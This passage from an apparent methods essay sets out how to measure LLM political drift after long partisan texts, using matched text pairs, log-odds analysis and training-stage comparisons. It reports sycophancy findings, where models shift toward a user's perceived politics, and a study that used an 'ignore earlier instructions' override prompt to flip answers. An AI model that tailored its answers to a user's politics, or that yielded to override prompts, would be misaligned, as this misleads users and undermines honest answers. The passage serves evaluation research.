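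Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*) trained a model to treat the two political sides alike. They test this by making the same request about paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two responses use similar framing and rhetoric, and helpfulness consistency measures whether the model gives direct, substantial answers. A model that hedges about everything does well only on sentiment consistency, while one that eagerly argues whatever the user asks does well only on helpfulness consistency.

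The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on both goals at once, with about 500 prompts for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored responses during training, and GPT-5.5 scored them in the final test.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
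| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |

The small model outscored every frontier model in the comparison, but it had trained on much the same list of manipulation techniques that the final judge used. The improvement still carried over to a rather different test, in which the trained model valued the lives of people from different groups more equally. A consistent model isn't necessarily centrist, since it could describe socialism and capitalism with equal care and still choose the progressive answer to most survey questions. These scores also don't show how it would respond to 80,000 words on one side.

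The predicted curve depends on what neutrality training teaches. A model that learns to decline political questions would give flat curves in both directions if it could decline, but Geng and colleagues allowed only "support" or "oppose". A model that learns to argue against whatever it has just read would resist both kinds of book equally. Only a pull toward the centre predicts different curves for the two directions in a left-leaning model. Progressive drift would stop early, and conservative drift would continue until the answers were evenly split. GPT-5 ended at about 29% conservative answers after the conservative books, still well short of an even split.

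But a strong pull toward the centre should have kept the baseline there too. If training pushes the answers left with force L, and the pull toward the centre grows in proportion to the distance, with strength k, the baseline settles at L/k. Books that push with equal force, u, then move it by u/k in either direction, which makes the curves symmetrical again. To explain the asymmetry, the pull would have to grow more than proportionally with distance, or switch on only when the context contains something partisan. In the second case, a bare survey question would not trigger the pull, even if the model's answer was partisan, but a manifesto would. This is possible, but none of these studies measured it.

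### The same books at each stage of training

A finished model's answers can't show which of these causes produced its drift, because several of them produce the same curve. Progressive drift could stop early because the model was trained on the book, because its answers were already suited to a progressive user, or because something pulls them toward the centre. The causes also affect one another. Reward models inherit preferences from pretraining, and fine-tuning data often come from models that have already had feedback training.

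A better comparison would give the same books to one model at successive stages of its training. This is possible with some open models, including Olmo 3, whose developers publish the version produced by each stage. The results should differ depending on whether the cause is pretraining or feedback training.

| Cause | Curves in the base model | Change after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar books or arguments | Progressive curve already stops early | Little change in shape |
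| Constant lean in the reward scores | Similar log-odds shifts in both directions | Baseline moves left, log-odds shifts stay the same |
| Sycophancy | No special response to the user's likely politics | Early jump, larger after conservative books |
| Default character | No pull back to the baseline | Early plateaus in both directions |
| Pull toward the centre | No pull to the centre | Early stop only when a book moves answers away from the centre |

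Because so many of the base model's written answers are unusable, an evaluator could instead compare the probabilities it assigns to "support" and "oppose", as *The One-Word Census* did with one-word answers. Even then, fine-tuning changes not only a model's opinions but also how it follows instructions and uses its context, so a new curve after that stage wouldn't necessarily have a political cause. Training copies of one base model on mirrored political data, as Liu and colleagues did, would help separate political effects from these other changes.

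Geng and colleagues tested only finished models. Ceron, Bhatia, Liu and their colleagues, and *The One-Word Census*, compared training stages but used only short prompts, so their results don't show when in training the difference between the two curves appears.

Liu and colleagues tested how easily a prompt could overturn a model's political lean and found that this depended on the model's training history. They took versions of Llama-3.1-8B that leaned Democratic after two stages of training and told them to ignore earlier instructions and pick the Republican answer. Versions that had been neutral after the first stage changed 39% of their Democratic answers, compared with 14% for versions that had leaned Democratic from the start and only 2% for versions that had first leaned Republican.

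In the mirror-image test, versions that ended up leaning Republican gave up 10% of their Republican answers if they had started neutral and 2% if they had leaned Republican throughout. These percentages count only answers that could still change, so the gap isn't explained by how many answers each version had left to change. The training sets also covered both sides' answers in matching proportions. The pattern didn't hold for versions whose lean had reversed during training, and it comes from one small model. Still, it shows that a model can shift more easily in one direction than the other even when its developers have trained it on a symmetrical range of political data.

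## How an evaluator can tell the explanations apart

The reading experiment by Geng and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because its conservative and progressive books differed in much more than their politics. With two books per side at three lengths, it also gives only a rough curve of how drift changes with exposure. A better experiment would compare matched texts at many lengths, then add six smaller tests for the explanations that predict similar curves.

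### Texts that differ only in direction

The evaluator starts by writing pairs of texts that argue opposite sides of an issue. For example, one text might argue for rent control with two studies, a tenant's story and a reply to an objection. The other would argue against it with the same structure, using a landlord's story instead of a tenant's. The two texts match in length and style and bear on the same survey questions.

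Argument quality is the hardest thing to match. A left-leaning model would be a poor judge because it might mark down a good conservative argument. Readers from both parties could rate the texts instead, and the evaluator could keep the pairs in which both texts score about equally. One pair isn't enough, because its conservative text may still be better written. Ten or more pairs would show how much the result varies from text to text.

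Longer excerpts from a book also cover more subjects. The evaluator can avoid this by writing many short, self-contained passages and joining them in random order. The text at each length is then a random sample of the same material.

Each pair also needs a neutral text of the same length, to show the effect of reading any text. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of such a control. The study tested whether an assistant's stored notes about a user's private life affect unrelated professional tasks. In one scenario, the notes mention that the user skims novels, and the assistant must choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue.

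Each of the 105 scenarios ran with no notes, with notes that reflected a trait such as impatience, and with neutral notes of the same structure, length and level of detail. The researchers then counted how many of the important settings changed from their no-notes value to a worse one. Across eight models, the rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with the biased notes and 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones. The neutral notes did have some effect, so without them the researchers would have blamed the traits for slightly too much. (The high rates are a worst case, because an automated loop had rewritten the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2.)

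Dabas and colleagues also tested whether shared vocabulary explained the effect. They moved each set of biased notes to another scenario for the same trait, where the notes and the task shared no key words. 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 41% remained in GPT-5.4. Political texts could have the same problem if they repeat the wording of the survey questions, so the evaluator should word the two differently.

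### Lengths, answers and actions

An evaluator could measure drift at six text lengths, doubling from 2,500 to 80,000 tokens. If the evidence in a text grows with the square root of its length, small shifts should grow by about 40% with each doubling. If drift has saturated, further doublings should add nothing. A seventh test with a single page would also be useful, since a model that is guessing at the user's views might shift after that little text.

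Each question should go to a fresh copy of the context, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. The evaluator should ask every question many times without any text, and repeat this baseline at the end of the experiment. The difference between the two baselines shows how many answers change by chance. It could also reveal a change in the model itself, since *AMEL* warns that a provider can silently update the model behind a name.

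An evaluator also needs to balance the wording of the questions. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed short conversations in which a user disputes a model's moral judgement, and compared each with a copy that lacked only the user's objection. When the models had to answer yes or no, the objection pushed them toward "no" whichever way the question was phrased. If a political survey always asks whether the model supports a policy, an evaluator could mistake this shift toward "no" for a change of opinion. Asking half the time whether the model opposes the policy would cancel out the shift.

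Unusable answers can change the measured effect substantially. In *AMEL*, about 7% of responses weren't clearly yes or no, and the share was higher at baseline (9.7%) than after mostly negative histories (6.3%). Under the least favourable assumption about the missing answers, the study's overall effect shrank from 0.17 standard deviations to about 0.03. An evaluator should therefore report refusals separately for each condition and not count them as neutral.

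The evaluator needs both the net shift relative to the neutral text and the flip rate after subtracting the rate between the two baselines. A text that raises the flip rate without a net shift has disturbed the model's answers without persuading it of anything.

An evaluator should test actions separately because they can change when stated answers don't. The evaluator could have the model divide a city's housing budget or choose which applications to approve, and use a fixed rule to decide which choices count as conservative. Geng and colleagues left this judgement to another language model, which may have its own leanings. Dabas and colleagues scored their tool settings with fixed rules, which makes the results easier to check.

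### How many independent observations there are

Ten thousand answers to 50 questions carry less information than ten thousand independent observations, because answers to the same question tend to be correlated. *AMEL* had 8,387 measurements of drift from only 63 items, which by its calculation carried about as much information as 870 independent measurements.

The usual remedy is a bootstrap clustered by item. The evaluator draws 50 questions at random from the original 50 with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The result is then recalculated using every answer to the drawn questions. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of results give a confidence interval. Each repetition should also redraw the text pairs, because the evaluator wants to learn about conservative and progressive writing in general, not just the ten pairs tested.

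A reasonable experiment might use 40 questions, ten pairs of texts, ten neutral texts, six lengths and five answers per combination. That makes 36,000 answers per model, plus about 4,000 for the baseline. Huang and Zhang collected about 760,000 answers across eleven models, so the number is manageable, although their conversations were far shorter than 80,000 tokens.

### A worked analysis of one question

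In an invented example, a model gives the progressive answer to one question 80% of the time. The evaluator tests it with matched texts, and the table below shows the results for three of the six lengths. Each gain is the change in log-odds from the baseline.

| Length | Conservative answers after conservative text | Gain | Progressive answers after progressive text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
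| None | 20% | – | 80% | – |
| Short | 40% | 0.98 | 84% | 0.27 |
| Medium | 55% | 1.59 | 84% | 0.27 |
| Long | 70% | 2.23 | 84% | 0.27 |

Headroom seems to explain the results at the short length but not at the long length. At the short length, the conservative text moved the model 25% of the available distance and the progressive text moved it 20%. At the long length, the figures are 63% and 20%. If both texts had converted the same fraction of opposing answers at the long length, the progressive text would have brought the model to 92.5%, not 84%.

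The log-odds formula doesn't support the headroom explanation either. Equal evidence would produce equal gains in log-odds, and a gain of 2.23 in the progressive direction would take the model from 80% to 97%. With matched texts and a single question, gains this unequal count against any explanation based only on the starting position. Either the model responds to the two directions differently, or the texts are less well matched than they seemed.

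An evaluator also has to check whether the difference between the two gains could be chance. With 100 answers in every condition, the difference at the long length is 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.2. At the short length it is 0.71, with an interval of about −0.5 to 1.9, so it could easily be chance.

About two-thirds of the uncertainty at the long length comes from the baseline. If the measured baseline is too progressive, the conservative gain looks too large and the progressive gain too small, so the error enters the comparison of the two gains twice. It is therefore worth collecting several times as many answers for the baseline as for any other condition.

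### The same curves from a mixture of questions

Averaging over many questions can produce exactly these curves even if there is no difference between directions. Suppose a survey has 100 questions. On 84 of them, the model favors the progressive answer by odds of 20 to 1, so it gives that answer about 95% of the time. On the other 16, it favors the conservative answer by odds of 20,000 to 1. The overall baseline is again 80% progressive.

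Now suppose the conservative and progressive texts are equally strong at every length and have the same effect on every question. Each text multiplies the odds of its own side's answer by 8 at the short length, and by about 17 and by 36 at the two longer lengths.

| Odds multiplied by | Conservative answers after conservative texts | Progressive answers after progressive texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 20% | 80.0% |
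| 8 | 40% | 83.5% |
| 17 | 55% | 83.8% |
| 36 | 70% | 83.9% |

The conservative curve keeps climbing, while the progressive curve rises early and levels off with most of the conservative answers unchanged. But the gain on each question is the same in both directions, reaching 3.58 at the long length. The progressive texts quickly shift the last few wavering answers on the 84 questions and barely affect the 16 firm ones. Converting the pooled percentages to log-odds, as in the single-question example, would give gains of 2.23 for the conservative texts and 0.27 for the progressive texts, which would wrongly suggest that the model responds differently to the two sides.

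The remedy is to calculate the gain for each question before averaging. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) uses per-question log-odds for this reason.

Firm answers are hard to measure. If a model gives the same answer 21 times out of 21, the true chance of the other answer could still be as high as 13%, as Huang and Zhang point out, or it could be one in a million. If the model exposes its token probabilities, the evaluator can read the odds directly. Otherwise, the fairest comparison uses questions on which the model's answers sometimes vary, with progressive-leaning and conservative-leaning questions matched for how firmly the model answers them.

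Across the ten models in Huang and Zhang's main analysis, a user's mildly worded opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often on items where the model was unsure than on firm items, where its answer never varied. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect averaged 25.5 points overall but 91.7 points on the ten items closest to an even split. The firm items still can't be left out, because they were numerous enough to supply about half the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

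### Six tests that separate the explanations

If the imbalance comes from the starting position, it should reverse when a model starts on the other side. The easiest check is to look at questions where the model already gives the conservative answer. A better one is to fine-tune two copies of a model on mirrored political data. Huang and Cai instead write the model's first answer themselves and run every item with both possible answers. But a planted answer doesn't fully replace a real leaning. When Huang and Zhang planted an answer that a model seldom gave, nine of ten models often went back to their usual answer, almost regardless of what the user said. A planted answer therefore needs its own control without the persuasive text.

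An evaluator can distinguish headroom from the addition of evidence in log-odds by having a model read two opposed texts in both orders. If headroom is the explanation and each text converts a quarter of the opposing answers, a model that starts at 80% progressive ends at 70% when it reads the progressive text last, but at about 64% when it reads the conservative text last. If evidence adds up in log-odds, the order makes no difference.

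But many models also have order effects unrelated to politics. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal cases and found that reversing the order of the two parties' arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) found that seven models relied most on whichever piece of evidence came first. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Gemma 4 and found that the order effect varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headings and how closely the two texts repeated each other. The evaluator should therefore keep the headings identical and measure the ordinary order effect with pairs of non-political texts.

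To test whether a model treated a text as evidence, an evaluator can tell it that the studies it read were invented, then ask the questions again. The answers should return to the baseline if the text worked as evidence, but much of the drift may remain if it worked by setting a tone or suggesting what the user believes. The retraction should withdraw the studies without asserting the opposite conclusion, which would be new evidence for the other side.

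A retraction test needs some cases in which the answer should change back and others in which it shouldn't. If it had only the first kind, the overcorrecting models that Park and colleagues tested would have looked excellent. For a political text, the evaluator could give the model two independent sets of studies supporting the same side, then withdraw one set or both.

An evaluator can test for biased assimilation by having the model rate the evidence. It proves little if the model rates evidence that supports its view more highly than evidence that opposes it, because a fair reader would do so too. The evaluator can instead have the model rate a study's methods twice, in separate contexts, once with the result hidden and once with it visible. Any change in the rating must come from the result, and the evaluator can compare it with the change that the model's baseline would justify. For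 biased assimilation to explain the drift, the ratings must also predict how far the model's answers move.

Outside politics, there is some evidence that models are pulled toward what they already favour. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in nine models doing arithmetic, a wrong value was more persuasive when the model already gave it more support. But the log-odds formula also predicts that an answer with 30% support is easier to bring above 50% than one with 1%. Only a larger gain in log-odds for answers that started with more support would indicate a separate pull.

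Changing what the user says about a text tests whether the model uses the text as a clue about the user. The evaluator might introduce the same conservative text with "I wrote this", "I have to write a critique of this" or nothing. If the model is fitting its answers to what the user seems to want to hear, the text should shift those answers much less when the user clearly disagrees with the text.

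An evaluator should vary the asker's identity and opinion separately. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that all 13 models it tested shifted toward the politics suggested by an identity label, even when the user expressed no opinion. Most also shifted toward an opinion from a user with no label, though Kimi K2.5 moved away from it. The model that shifted most in response to labels was not the one that shifted most in response to opinions. A neutral asker is also a useful comparison. When Törnberg and Schimmel had the asker claim to be a university researcher auditing AI, each model's share of answers closer to Democrats stayed within five points of its baseline.

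Comparing training stages can show when the imbalance first appears. Besides OLMo 3, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 as models with published versions from several stages. The comparison needs more than one training route, because the same stage can have different effects. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed a bias toward harmless options through the 32-billion-parameter OLMo models. The bias jumped at the preference-training stage in the Instruct version but stayed near its starting value in the Think version, which went through the same stages. The data probably mattered more than the stage, since one set of preference data ranked chat responses and the other ranked reasoning.

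An effect's average size can also hide changes in where it occurs. Huang and Cai followed 741 versions of models from 30 training histories and found that most already yielded to users before post-training began. But later training shaped which items a finished model yielded on most. For Tülu 3 8B, using the version just after preference training to predict those items removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. Political drift may work the same way, so an evaluator should compare stages question by question.

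The table lists what each explanation predicts for a model that starts on the progressive side and reads well-matched texts. If matching the texts removes the imbalance, the original books caused it and the six tests are unnecessary.

| Explanation | Start on the conservative side | Swap the order of opposed texts | Retract a text | Rate the evidence | Name the asker | Compare training stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
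| Headroom: each text converts the same fraction | Progressive texts now move answers further | The later text has more effect | No clear prediction | No unfair gap | The same fraction changes | The imbalance follows the baseline |
| Evidence adds up in log-odds | Progressive texts move percentages further, but log-odds gains stay equal | No effect | Answers return to baseline | No unfair gap | Log-odds gains stay the same | The baseline may move, but gains stay equal |
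| Pull toward the favoured side, as in biased assimilation | Conservative texts now produce larger log-odds gains | The favoured side does better in either order | Congruent texts leave more drift behind | Congruent evidence scores higher than the baseline justifies | Little change | Unequal gains appear along with the lean |
| Guess about what the user wants | Conservative texts still move answers further | Opposed texts reveal little about the user, so little drift | Drift remains if the user still seems to agree with the text | Ratings follow the asker's politics | The text's own effect mostly disappears | The effect grows with the tendency to agree with users |
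| Learned pull toward the centre | Conservative drift now stops early | Answers end nearer the centre in either order | No clear prediction | No unfair gap | Little change | The early stop appears only after the relevant training |

These causes can operate together, and then the results won't match any single row. For example, a model might add up evidence in log-odds and also adjust to the user. It would then be useful to remove one cause, such as by naming the asker, and measure how much of the imbalance disappears.

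### Why one model can't stand for the others

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter. Ten copies of a model played people with different views on subsidies for electric cars. After each of 20 rounds of discussion, every copy rated six statements, three favouring subsidies and three opposing them. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour).

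In one version, five copies started as committed supporters and five as committed opponents. A control group answered the same survey for 20 rounds without discussion. The table gives the average distance copies moved from their starting scores and the share of copies still on their original side after discussion.

| Model | Distance moved, with discussion | Distance moved, without discussion | Still on original side after discussion |
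|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.17 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 60% |

An evaluator who tested only GPT-4.1 would conclude that discussion barely affects a committed position, and one who tested only Claude Opus 5 would conclude the opposite. A control group without discussion is just as important, because GPT-4.1 moved slightly further without discussion than with it, so its shift of 0.16 isn't evidence of persuasion. All control copies of the five models stayed on their original side, so the changes of side came from the discussion. However, the control copies also didn't write any statements, so hearing others and having to argue may each have contributed.

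The study is small, with three to five runs per condition. But when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues repeated the discussions with less committed characters on a second topic, the four-day working week, the models ranked in much the same order by how much disagreement remained. A protocol for reading should therefore include several models and report each one separately, since an average of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5 would not accurately describe either model.

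### When drift is a fault

A model ought to change its answer when a document gives it good reason to. A test that counted all drift as failure would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its answers, even though such a model would be useless for reading new evidence. Whether drift is a fault therefore depends on the question and on the quality of the text.

Equal movement in both directions is also the wrong target. In the single-question example, an ideal reasoner who started at 80% and met equally strong evidence for either side would fall 50 points or rise 17. On a question of fact, the evidence may not be equally strong. If one side's case depends on invented studies, a model that moves equally far for both sides is treating false evidence like true evidence.

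*Martingale Score* (2025) turns the martingale property into a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer: a sound reasoner's present belief shouldn't predict the direction of its next change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) writes the test as

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε

where b is the present belief, Δb is the next change and ε is random variation. A β₁ of zero is consistent with rational updating. A positive value indicates entrenchment, because beliefs move further in the direction they already lean, and a negative value indicates overreaction.

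Mirrored texts would give a misleading result on this test. If half the texts favour each side, the ideal reasoner in the example starts at 80% and ends at 97% after one kind and 30% after the other, an average of about 64%. This predictable fall would register as overreaction. The test works only when evidence arrives as it does in reality, where it supports a well-founded belief more often than it opposes it. Real experimental results in the order they came out would be suitable, but not a balanced set of political essays.

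Noise can also make β₁ negative even when the belief hasn't changed, because a measurement that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. To avoid this, the evaluator can use half of the baseline answers to estimate b and the other half to calculate Δb.

Many political questions can't be settled by evidence alone, such as how much liberty to give up for security. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that models mostly hold their position when they can check a user's claim, and are more likely to follow the user when checking is difficult. Where there is nothing to check, it recommends asking a model for evidence and competing arguments instead of a verdict. By that standard, whether a model can still describe both sides fairly after reading a long conservative book matters more than whether its own answer moves from 20% to 30%.

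Users sometimes want a large shift. A novelist who asks for a conservative character needs the model to move, but someone who uploads a conservative book and later asks a neutral question about tax hasn't asked for that. Bućan and colleagues argue that a model's readiness to move is neither good nor bad in itself, because it may reflect an ability to represent many viewpoints or merely a habit of agreeing.

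Drift is most clearly a fault when the text has no bearing on the decision. A user's taste for skimming novels is no reason to skip a safety check, so Dabas and colleagues could count every change for the worse as an error without settling any political dispute. The same standard applies to the neutral text in the reading protocol. If reading 80,000 words of railway history changes a model's answer on gun control, the model has made a mistake, whichever direction the answer moved.
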